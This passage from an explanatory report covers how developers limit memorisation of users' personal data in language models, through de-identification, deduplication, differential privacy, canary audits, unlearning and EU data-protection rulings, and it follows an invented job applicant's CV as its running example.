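That is still a small number, and distillation reduced memorization overall. The small model memorized 0.17% of the texts when trained on them directly and 0.07% with either kind of distillation. But the researchers prompted the teacher with the first 50 tokens of each training text, which makes it more likely to repeat what it has memorized. A developer would do something similar by having a model trained on flagged chats continue those same chats, then training the assistant on the results. If the model wrote out the applicant's phone number, the number would enter the assistant's training data as ordinary text.

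## Ways to limit what reaches the weights

The surest way to keep the applicant's phone number out of a model is to keep it out of the training data. A developer can mask personal details, delete repeated text or replace real conversations with invented ones. Differential privacy is applied during training and limits how much any one record can change the model.

### De-identification

Traditional de-identification tools search for fixed patterns, such as ten digits in a row or an @ sign inside a word. OpenAI says in its announcement of Privacy Filter that such rules can work well for narrow cases but often miss subtler personal details. Privacy Filter, a free language model released in April 2026, uses the words on both sides of a token to classify it as personal or not. It looks for names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets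 such as passwords. Other software can then replace what it finds with placeholders.

OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of the tool internally. In an overview of its privacy measures, OpenAI (2025) says it uses a tool of the same name to mask personal information in training data. It also says it separates ChatGPT conversations from users' accounts before using them to improve models.

In the model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) reports the tool's recall (the share of personal information it finds) and precision (the share of flagged text that is personal).

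| Test text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in several languages | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Synthetic medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on a tenth of the training examples | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Short English texts with a clue before the detail ("my home number is …") | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Short English texts with the clue after the detail | 70.5% | 86.9% |
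| The detail alone, with no clue | 58.4% | 81.6% |

Precision on medical and legal questions is low partly because the dataset labels only details about the person asking, so masking anyone else's name counts as an error. The low recall is more worrying, though fine-tuning on similar text largely fixed it.

Recall also depends on the type of detail. The tool found 92% of phone numbers that followed a clue but only 32% of those without one. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%. A CV often has an unlabelled address and phone number at the top, although the rest of the document would probably help the tool more than these very short test texts did. OpenAI advises extra caution with human resources, medical and legal documents, and recommends human review for such uses.

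Even with 98% recall, the tool would miss about 10,000 of the 500,000 personal details in a dataset of 100,000 conversations with five details each. A miss could be particularly harmful if the tool masked the applicant's number in her message but left it in the assistant's reply, because the model might then memorize the number.

The errors don't affect everyone equally. OpenAI warns that the tool may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. In a test with invented multilingual text, its recall was 92% for Mandarin Chinese and 80% for Hausa, a West African language.

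A perfect filter for these eight categories would still leave the applicant's story in place. None of the categories covers employers, job titles or illnesses. Suppose 200,000 people have worked in hospital administration in her country. One in 100 of them worked for her first employer, one in 200 for her second, and one in 50 had a career gap like hers. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who match all three by chance is

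200,000 × 1/100 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 0.2

Someone who found a matching profile on a networking site could therefore be fairly sure it was hers, and would learn from the CV that the gap was for medical treatment. This is a linkage attack, which combines outside information with a dataset that has no names. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that de-identification is increasingly inadequate because nobody can predict everything an attacker might link to a dataset.

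Masking more text would make it harder to link a conversation to a person, but it could also remove what the model needs to learn. A classifier that detects stalking can probably still learn from text in which a placeholder replaces the target's address. An assistant learning to edit CVs would learn little from CVs without employers, dates or job titles.

### Deduplication

Developers remove duplicates partly because models memorize repeated text more easily. OpenAI says it removes them to make its models less likely to learn about private individuals. In OpenAI's email experiment, the small Qwen model ranked a typical code first out of 10,000 after 16 copies but only about 625th after eight.

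Deduplication's effect on real conversations is less certain, because how often a name appeared in the German hospital records explained only a small part of whether models revealed it. Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything, and training for five passes over the data will still use that copy five times.

Near-copies are harder to find than exact ones. If the applicant adapts her CV for eight jobs and pastes each version into a new chat, no two conversations are identical, but all eight contain her phone number. A tool that compares whole conversations could keep all eight. Comparing shorter passages would catch more repetition, but it might also delete standard phrases that many people use.

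Developers sometimes repeat text on purpose. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a paper on a language model trained with differential privacy, reports sampling documents from some sources up to seven times because the sources differed in quality. A safety team may also want to know that hundreds of accounts sent the same prompt, but it can keep that count separately and train on one copy.

### Synthetic replacements

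A developer can avoid both problems by training on text that no user wrote. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish synthetic data made without real data from synthetic data based on real examples. A model asked to "write a CV for a hospital administrator" draws only on what it learned in training, but one asked to imitate the applicant's CV also receives her details.

Writing training examples from general knowledge works well when developers can describe what they need, such as more CVs for a classifier that wrongly flags them. But without real data, they can hardly check how realistic the examples are.

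Basing synthetic text on real conversations can make it more realistic, but Ponomareva and colleagues call it a "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is inherently private. A model fine-tuned on conversations can repeat parts of them in the text it writes. A developer can fine-tune the model with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on this risk.

### What differential privacy guarantees

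Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to decide which details are personal. It compares two datasets that are the same except that one contains an extra record, such as the applicant's conversation. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets x and x′ and every set of possible outcomes E,

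Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M could be a whole training run and E could be "the model writes this phone number when given this name". The rule also applies with x and x′ swapped, so adding the conversation cannot raise or lower the probability of any outcome by much. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two probabilities must be.

When δ (delta) is negligible, e^ε is also the largest factor by which the result can multiply an observer's odds that the record was in the data. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that the applicant's CV was in a classifier's training set. The table shows the highest probability the employer could reach after studying the classifier.

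| ε | Largest change in the odds | 10% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 45% |
| 3 | 20 times | 69% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.96% |

These limits cover the worst case, including an attacker with unlimited computing power, and real attacks usually achieve much less. A model trained at ε = 8 may therefore be quite safe in practice, but the guarantee alone is weak evidence of that.

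The δ term allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each conversation in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With 100,000 conversations and a δ of 1 in 100,000, it would publish one conversation on average, so δ needs to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee also covers anything computed from the output without further use of the original data. If a privately trained model generates synthetic chats and a developer trains a classifier on them, the guarantee covers the classifier too.

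However, a developer who reuses the same records has to add up the ε values. Retraining a classifier on the same flagged conversations every month for two years, at ε = 1 each time, would add up to a total ε of as much as 24. More careful calculations can often lower that total, but it still grows with each reuse.

### Training with clipping and noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for a batch of examples. This is a list of numbers, one per weight, that describes how to change the weights to lower the penalty. DP-SGD calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each example, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds them up, adds random noise and divides by the batch size B:

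update = (1/B) · (Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

The noise for each weight comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. If C is 1 and the CV's gradient has length 20, clipping shrinks the gradient to length 1, so including the CV can change the sum by at most 1. The noise then makes that change hard to detect.

Common patterns survive the noise because many examples push the weights in the same direction. *VaultGemma* used batches of about 518,000 examples and a σ of about 0.61. A pattern shared by 1% of a batch could contribute up to 5,180 times as much to the update as a detail found in one example, while the noise stays the same. Larger batches therefore make private training more accurate.

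They also increase the computation that training requires. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025), which presents Google's software for this kind of training, describes the method as computationally intensive and difficult to implement correctly. The *VaultGemma* team used 2,048 chips to train a model with only a billion parameters, and shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens to make larger batches feasible.

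Training fewer weights can reduce the total noise that differential privacy adds. Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024), in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, fine-tuned a Google model with 8 billion parameters on film reviews, business reviews and news. They got better synthetic text by training about 20 million added weights than by training all the model's weights. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, so training 400 times fewer weights makes it 20 times shorter. Training only 41,000 weights gave worse results, presumably because so few weights can't learn enough.

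### Protecting a record or a person

A guarantee is only as broad as its privacy unit, the amount of data that one of the two datasets contains and the other doesn't. If the unit is a conversation and the applicant has ten conversations in the dataset, the limits multiply. At ε = 1 per conversation, an observer's odds that she contributed could change by a factor of up to

e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000

This is far weaker than the factor of 2.7 that "ε = 1" suggests. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) therefore recommends protecting each user's records as a whole, and compares two methods. The first limits the number of records per user and makes the guarantee for each record strict enough to cover them together. With ten records per user and a target of ε = 1, each record would need ε = 0.1. The second adapts DP-SGD to limit each user's combined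 contribution to an update.

Protecting users doesn't necessarily protect the people they write about. A stalking victim whose address appears in only one user's conversations would be protected, but someone many users discuss might not be. For example, if twenty applicants name the same referee and one applicant's conversations are removed, the other nineteen applicants' conversations still name the referee.

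*VaultGemma* uses a sequence of 1,024 tokens as its unit, with ε at most 2. A long document can take up several sequences, and repeated sequences count as separate units. For a sequence included seven times, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million. This unit may suit web pages, but it would suit chats poorly because one person can write thousands of messages.

### What private training costs in accuracy

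Google trained VaultGemma privately from the start on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
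| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

*VaultGemma* concludes that private training now produces models that perform about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between the model and Gemma 3, because the model uses the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

The large loss on trivia would be expected in theory, because DP-SGD limits the influence of facts that appear in only a few documents, much as it does with personal details. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also measured how factual the models' texts were. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2% and Gemma 3 averaged 51.9%. On scientific topics, VaultGemma's 39.5% was close to GPT-2's 39.1%.

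*VaultGemma* also tested for memorization by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples. The model never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some. This is good evidence about long passages, but a model could pass the test and still complete a ten-digit number. The formal guarantee does limit how much a single sequence can teach it to do so.

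Developers of assistants are more likely to apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than private pre-training. *VaultGemma* warns that this protects only the fine-tuning data. If a developer had already used the same flagged chats in pre-training, private fine-tuning wouldn't remove what the model had memorized from them.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports how much differential privacy lowered the scores of several small models. At ε = 3, scores on four measures fell by 4% to 13% for Gemma-2-2B and by 16% to 53% for Llama-3.2-1B, so the loss depends heavily on the model and the task. Loosening the guarantee to ε = 8 recovered little of the loss. On one measure, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.926 without differential privacy, 0.871 at ε = 3 and 0.874 at ε = 8. If this pattern is typical, a developer who uses differential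 privacy might as well choose the stricter setting.

### Private summaries and usage statistics

URANIA applies differential privacy to summaries of conversations, for which Clio relies on instructions to models, minimum cluster sizes and an automated audit. Liu, Cohen and colleagues changed the steps that could reveal a single conversation:

1. Software turns the conversations into embeddings, and a private version of k-means finds the cluster centres.
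2. The system adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and drops clusters that then seem too small.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
4. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent words.
5. Another model writes the summary from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the summary never receives a conversation, so planted instructions like those in CLIOPATRA could influence at most five keywords from each planted conversation. They couldn't make the summary quote someone else's diagnosis. This protection doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions to leave out names.

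The tradeoff is a loss of detail. Liu, Cohen and colleagues tested URANIA on public chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by an ordinary summarizing system URANIA also found. Each total below is the sum of the ε values for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the choice of keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
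| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting allows the odds to change by a factor of about 148, and it misses most topics, producing about 300 clusters compared with about 3,700 at the loosest private setting. A developer with more conversations could probably do better, because the noise doesn't grow with the dataset. The guarantee covers only one conversation at a time, and Liu, Cohen and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to later work.

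A model acting as judge preferred the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But both private and ordinary summaries scored poorly when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports a test in which an attacker tried to tell whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against URANIA and 0.58 against a simplified imitation of Clio, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The difference favours URANIA, but the attack barely worked on either system. CLIOPATRA gives a much stronger reason to want a formal guarantee.

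Google already uses differential privacy for simpler statistics. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. If users have agreed to help improve the app, their phones encrypt and upload some transcripts. A server can decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that runs published code. There, a Gemma model assigns each transcript to a topic, and the system adds noise to the total for each topic.

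Google receives only the noisy totals, with ε = 1 for each user in the published example. Developers can change the question they put to the model without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the noise protects the counts. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known weaknesses. These could expose transcripts during processing, which differential privacy doesn't prevent.

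A developer could use either system's output to decide what kinds of synthetic conversations to write, and the guarantee would also apply to the new text. But neither system is suited to finding a few abusive accounts, since both are designed to hide what only a few people do.

### Safety classifiers and rare violations

Google used differential privacy to train a safety classifier that checks the output of a language model on mobile devices, according to Kurakin and Ponomareva. Google fine-tuned a model on unsafe content with DP-SGD, had the model write a synthetic version of that content and trained the classifier on the result. Staff could filter and mix the synthetic examples freely without affecting the privacy guarantee.

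Google's account gives no ε, privacy unit or accuracy figures for this classifier, so outsiders can't judge how strong the protection is or how much it reduced accuracy. In experiments on public reviews and news, however, classifiers trained on private synthetic text often did better than classifiers trained directly on the original texts with DP-SGD, perhaps because the model that wrote the synthetic text had already learned from public text.

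Google had used private training before. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes its use for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Models on phones may need more protection because outsiders can examine them more easily than models on a company's servers. A classifier that runs only on a server and returns one label already reveals little, which weakens the case for accepting the drawbacks of differential privacy.

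Rare violations are another reason for caution. Differential privacy directly limits memorization as Feldman defined it, meaning how much including one example raises the probability that the model predicts its label. If δ is negligible and the privacy unit is one example, then

mem(x) ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

A single example can raise the probability of its label by at most 46 percentage points at ε = 1, and by at most 5 points at ε = 0.1. This would help the applicant, because the mistaken flag on her CV could hardly cause a lasting error in the classifier. But it would also prevent the classifier from learning much from the first example of a new kind of abuse.

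The limit rises quickly when several users send similar requests. With 20 examples at ε = 0.1 each, the combined ε is 2, and together they can raise the probability by up to 76 percentage points. The actual increase depends on how much of their shared pattern remains after clipping and noise.

Experiments confirm that private training can harm rare groups more than common ones. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found larger accuracy losses for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rare species in photographs. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which groups with larger gradients lose more to clipping, and groups with fewer examples have less shared signal to offset the noise.

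Private training can widen accuracy gaps even when the minority group isn't very small. *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020) used a set of face images in which 30% of the people were men. Private training at ε = 4.98 widened the gap in accuracy between men and women by 5.2 percentage points. A looser guarantee, ε = 16.2, hardly helped, as the gap still widened by 5.1 points.

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It describes training private models at ε = 8 on images from ten classes after removing some of the car pictures. With a quarter or half of the car pictures left, the private models recognized cars as well as ordinary models of the same overall accuracy. They did clearly worse only when a tenth were left and cars made up about 1% of the images.

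These results don't rule out private safety classifiers. Active learning can greatly raise the share of violations in a training set, so violations as a whole needn't be rare. But a new type of violation could still make up less than 1% of the set, and even the optimistic study found a problem in that range. A developer could train privately on real conversations and add invented examples of the rarest types. The invented examples need no protection if they contain nothing from users.

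Private fine-tuning also requires a lot of data. Google Research's *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* avoids the fixed overhead of private fine-tuning by making only the generated text private and keeping the model that wrote it internal.

### Auditing with canaries

A formal guarantee holds only if the software works as intended, and masking and deduplication offer no guarantee. Developers can test any of these protections by planting canaries in the training data and attacking the finished model. Balle and McKenna describe audits that also take measurements at every training step, which gives the auditor more information than an outsider who can only query the final model. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tests of this kind before anyone uses or shares synthetic data, even if its creators used differential privacy.

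For an audit of differential privacy, the developer creates several hundred canaries and puts a random half of them into the training set. An auditor then uses the model to guess which ones it trained on. If t is the share of included canaries that the auditor identifies, and f is the share of the others that the auditor wrongly identifies, the definition implies

ε ≥ ln((t − δ) / f)

Suppose the auditor correctly identifies 60% of the included canaries and wrongly identifies 5% of the excluded ones as included. With a negligible δ, ε must be at least ln 12, or about 2.5. If ε were 1, the auditor could identify at most 13.6% of the included canaries at that error rate, so a claim of ε = 1 would be false, barring sampling error. The likely cause would be a mistake in the software or in the calculation of ε.

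An unsuccessful attack proves much less. If the auditor picks 5% of each group, the formula gives only ε ≥ 0, which is always true. The model might be very private, or the attack might be weak. An audit can therefore disprove a privacy claim but can't replace the calculation behind it.

The number of canaries also matters. If an auditor tries to extract 100 canaries and recovers none, the true extraction rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate the auditor would recover none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a set of 100,000 similar conversations, about 3,000 would then be extractable.

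"Similar" is the hard condition to meet, as OpenAI's experiments with customer codes showed. An auditor who tests with a random string in an otherwise ordinary chat learns little about a CV that one person pasted in eight times with small changes. To test that case, a developer could invent applicants, give each a phone number and several versions of a CV, and run the conversations through the same masking and deduplication as real ones. If an auditor couldn't recover the numbers from the model, that would be fairly good evidence that phone numbers in CVs are protected, at least against the attacks tried. It wouldn't show whether the model had learned the reason for someone's career gap.

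## Deleting information after a model has been trained on it

Deleting a stored conversation doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. After a developer deletes the applicant's flagged CV on schedule, a model that has memorized her phone number can keep producing it for as long as someone runs the model, and newer models trained on that model's output may learn the number too.

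### From the flag to the last model

The table shows what happens to the CV under an invented training schedule. Only the two-year limit for the text and the seven-year limit for the score come from Anthropic's terms.

| Date | Event | Where details of the CV may remain |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | A monitor wrongly flags the conversation | Stored text |
| March 2027 | The developer fine-tunes a safety classifier on flagged chats | Text, classifier |
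| June 2027 | The developer fine-tunes an assistant on some of the same chats | Text, classifier, assistant |
| December 2028 | The two-year limit for the text ends | Classifier, assistant |
| January 2029 | The assistant writes training data for its successor | Classifier, both assistants |
| June 2030 | The developer retires the classifier and the first assistant | Successor |
| December 2033 | The seven-year limit for the score ends | Successor, if still in use |

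The successor would probably inherit little, since distillation passed on only a small share of memorized text in experiments by Borkar and colleagues. But the retired model may not be deleted. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model that nobody can query poses much less risk than one in service, but its weights could outlast the stored CV by decades.

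The applicant could ask for deletion before the two years are up. In its Non-User Privacy Policy, Anthropic recognizes a right to request deletion of personal data, with exceptions, but warns that requests about training data are complex to carry out. If Claude produces false details about someone, Anthropic promises a reasonable effort to correct them but cautions that this may not always be technically possible. It doesn't say whether deleting data from a training set affects models already trained on it.

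Staff would have to find a user's conversation before they could delete it. Anthropic separates flagged chats from user IDs before training on them, which protects users from curious employees but makes their data harder to locate later. Searching for a user's name would miss a copy in which software had masked the name but left the employment history.

### Retraining without the conversation

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two aims that people often combine under the word "unlearning". Removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the weights. Suppression means making a model less likely to output certain content, whatever its weights contain.

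The most reliable way to remove the CV is to take it out of the dataset and train a new model from scratch, because text that isn't used in training can't affect the weights. Retraining a large assistant for each request can cost far too much, but a developer could collect requests and handle them all in one new training run.

The work needed to remove the CV depends on which stage of training used it. If it was only in a fine-tuning set, the developer can return to the model from before fine-tuning and repeat that stage without the CV. A fine-tuning set of 100,000 conversations with 1,000 tokens each contains 100 million tokens, while VaultGemma's pre-training used 13 trillion, or 130,000 times as many. The developer would also have to repeat any later training stages and safety tests, but that is still much less work than starting again. If the CV was in the pre-training data, as Anthropic's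 policy would allow on a literal reading, there is no earlier model to return to.

Deleted information is easiest to remove from safety classifiers, because developers update them regularly and could drop deleted conversations from the training set each time. This works only if they start each update from the original base model. If they continue training the previous classifier, the new one starts with whatever the old one had memorized.

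A developer who expects many deletion requests can divide the training data into parts, called shards, and train one model on each. The system then averages the models' scores or takes a majority vote. With 20 shards, removing the CV means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. If the developer saved copies of that model during training, it can restart from the last copy made before the model trained on the CV, which on average saves about half of the retraining.

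The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If 60 people ask for deletion and each has one conversation in a random shard, the expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − (19/20)⁶⁰) ≈ 19

Sharding suits a classifier because averaging 20 scores is simple. To write each reply, an assistant built this way would need 20 large models, each trained on only a twentieth of the data. Bogen and colleagues add that developers can't apply such methods to models already trained in the usual way.

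### Changing the weights without retraining

Approximate unlearning tries to get the same result with less computation by adjusting the existing weights. A simple version reverses ordinary training. The program calculates which change to the weights would lower the penalty on the CV, then makes the opposite change, so the model becomes less likely to produce the digits of the phone number.

Some methods come with a proof that the adjusted model is close to one retrained without the data. Let A be the training procedure, D the full dataset, D′ the same dataset without the CV, and U the unlearning step. A common definition requires that, for every set of outcomes E,

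Pr[U(A(D)) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

and the same with the two sides swapped. This closely resembles the definition of differential privacy. In fact, a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 per conversation already satisfies it without any unlearning step, because including the CV could hardly have changed the outcome. Some researchers therefore argue that people whose data went into such a model don't need removal. That argument works for one request but gets weaker with each further one. After 100 requests, each for a single conversation, the combined ε could be as high as 100, which guarantees practically nothing.

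According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers developed nearly all the methods with such proofs for models that choose from a fixed set of answers. These methods could therefore suit a classifier, but they don't transfer easily to a model that writes text. Most unlearning methods for generative models instead try to suppress the unwanted content, and researchers usually judge them by prompting the model and checking whether that content appears.

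Such a test can miss a great deal. The simple method, which reverses training, might lower the probability of the applicant's number until the model gives it a lower probability than any other number. The model would then never write it, but someone who could see the probabilities of all possible numbers would find it at the bottom of the list. Reversing training on a whole CV could also make the model worse at editing other CVs, because CVs share most of their wording.

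Further training can also bring the content back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, fine-tuned the models on some of those facts, and tested them on the others, which the models could not have inferred from the first group. For facts learned in pre-training, the models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the supposedly deleted information must still have been in the weights. Unlearning looked more robust for information learned in a separate round of fine-tuning, which is how an assistant would most likely learn the contents of a flagged chat.

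Cooper describes a related experiment in which Javi Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and then extracted passages from *New York Times* articles. As in Liu and colleagues' tests with books, the passages had become hard to extract after ordinary chat training, so the experiment didn't test unlearning.

A developer needs to repeat the test after every later round of training, because an assistant that no longer completes the applicant's number might start doing so again after it is trained on other people's CVs.

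### Blocking the output

An output filter checks each reply before the user sees it, without changing the model's weights. If the applicant reports that the assistant reveals her phone number, the developer can add the number to a list and block any reply containing it.

The developer then has to keep the number to block it, which is awkward if she asked for its deletion. Storing only a hash, a scrambled code calculated from the number, doesn't help much, because there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers. Anyone who stole the list could hash them all within minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Adding a secret key to the calculation would prevent this as long as the key stayed secret.

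An output filter works best for exact strings. It could block the phone number, but it could hide the reason for her career gap only by recognizing every way of describing that reason. It also can't stop someone who obtains the weights from running the model without the filter. A classifier that returns only a category produces no text that would need filtering.

### Whether unlearning can do what deletion law asks

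Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased under certain conditions. Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning can't be relied on to satisfy such laws, because a method that removes data from training may not stop the model from revealing the information, and vice versa. For example, filtering the model's outputs won't be enough if a law requires a developer to remove someone's data from training.

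They illustrate the second problem with an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because the training set includes people's personal photographs of him. Similarly, a model can still output the name of the referee on the applicant's CV after that CV is deleted if other applicants also name him.

Another of their examples, a phone number, is less convincing. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like might generate a particular one even after a developer has removed every text containing it, but the chance of producing all ten digits correctly is negligible. For random identifiers, removal therefore does almost everything a person could reasonably want.

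The argument is stronger for facts that a model can infer. Suppose a developer retrains without the applicant's CV, and an employer gives the new model the rest of her employment history and asks about the gap. The model might correctly guess that she took medical leave, because it was trained on thousands of similar CVs. The guess could harm her, but deleting her data couldn't have prevented it.

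Bogen and colleagues want judges and policymakers to accept imperfect unlearning when it results from a reasonable effort. They cite a 2019 precedent in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from search results for a person's name in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying information. By analogy, an authority might accept a filter that stops an assistant from revealing a phone number. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the pages Google linked to belonged to other people, whereas a developer trains and controls its own model.

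### Whether weights contain personal data

A right to erase personal data from a model makes sense only if the model contains personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't contain any. It said that training breaks texts into tokens and keeps only the relationships between them. It concluded that people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

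Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states, declined to adopt any such general rule. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For that, two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use:

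- that anyone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that anyone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Hamburg's view is hard to defend as a rule for all models, since researchers have extracted an entire Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B. The EDPB's approach fits the experimental results better, because they show that memorization varies between models and between texts. But it also demands more of developers, who can't test every phone number. The EDPB accepts differential privacy and tests against known attacks as evidence, but notes that passing a test only shows that a model resists the attacks the developer tried.

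An assistant fine-tuned on flagged chats would have difficulty meeting this standard, because anyone can query it. The EDPB treats output filters as lowering the risk from queries but not from direct access to the weights. A safety classifier that only employees can use would have less difficulty, since authorities may expect less resistance to attack from an internal model than from a public one. Authorities should still consider what would happen if someone stole or published the classifier.

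The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, adds a more precise test. When someone uses a model to infer something about the applicant, the assessor can compare that model with a version trained without her data. If the inference works equally well with both, it comes from general knowledge and isn't grounds for treating the model as containing her data. If it works only with the original model and could affect her rights or interests, it relies on her data.

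Retraining from scratch allows the same comparison. Under this test, a correct guess about medical leave based on other people's CVs wouldn't make the model personal data, but a memorized phone number could. The two complaints are therefore easier to tell apart in the EDPB's draft than in the debate about unlearning, where people often expect one technique to deal with both.

The draft also covers membership inference. In one example, someone works out that a man called Alex was in a supposedly anonymous dataset built from a rowing club's records, which reveals that he is a member. A classifier trained only on flagged chats could similarly reveal that the applicant's CV had been flagged. No authority appears to have decided whether that would make the classifier's weights personal data. Much would depend on whether anyone with a copy of the CV could realistically get enough access to the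 classifier.

An attack counts only if its result is reliable enough to let someone treat the person differently. In the EDPB's example of an attack that isn't effective enough, the attacker infers the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which. But if an assistant writes the applicant's number in one reply out of 10,000, among random wrong numbers, an attacker could pick it out by counting. In 100,000 replies, her number would appear about ten times, while a random number would hardly ever appear twice.

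The same data may be anonymous for a company that receives it but personal for the company that holds the key to it. Anonymous data also becomes personal again if better attacks or new information make people identifiable. A model considered anonymous at its release in 2027 might therefore no longer be considered anonymous in 2030, even if its weights haven't changed. The EDPB also tells companies not to describe data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, which could affect how OpenAI and Anthropic describe the conversations they keep for training.

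According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*, the consultation on the draft runs until 30 October 2026, so the wording may change. The draft expressly leaves out how to interpret laws that require erasure. The EDPB has thus explained when a model may contain someone's data, but not whether approximate unlearning would count as erasing it. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB listed unlearning and other techniques for removing or suppressing personal data among the measures a company can take to reduce the impact on people, but it did not say that they satisfy Article 17.

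### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A German court has gone further on whether weights can contain a text, though under copyright law. GEMA, which represents composers, songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that both the "memorisation in the language models" and the reproduction of the lyrics in ChatGPT's replies infringed copyright.

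OpenAI and GEMA agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed on whether that left a copy in the model. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* explains that the court relied on how easily people could retrieve the lyrics. Simply asking for the text or refrain of a named song was enough, and the lyrics were too long and complex for the matches to be coincidence. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model, but the court disagreed. If other courts adopt this reasoning, a person would only need to show that the model reproduces their text, not which weights hold it.

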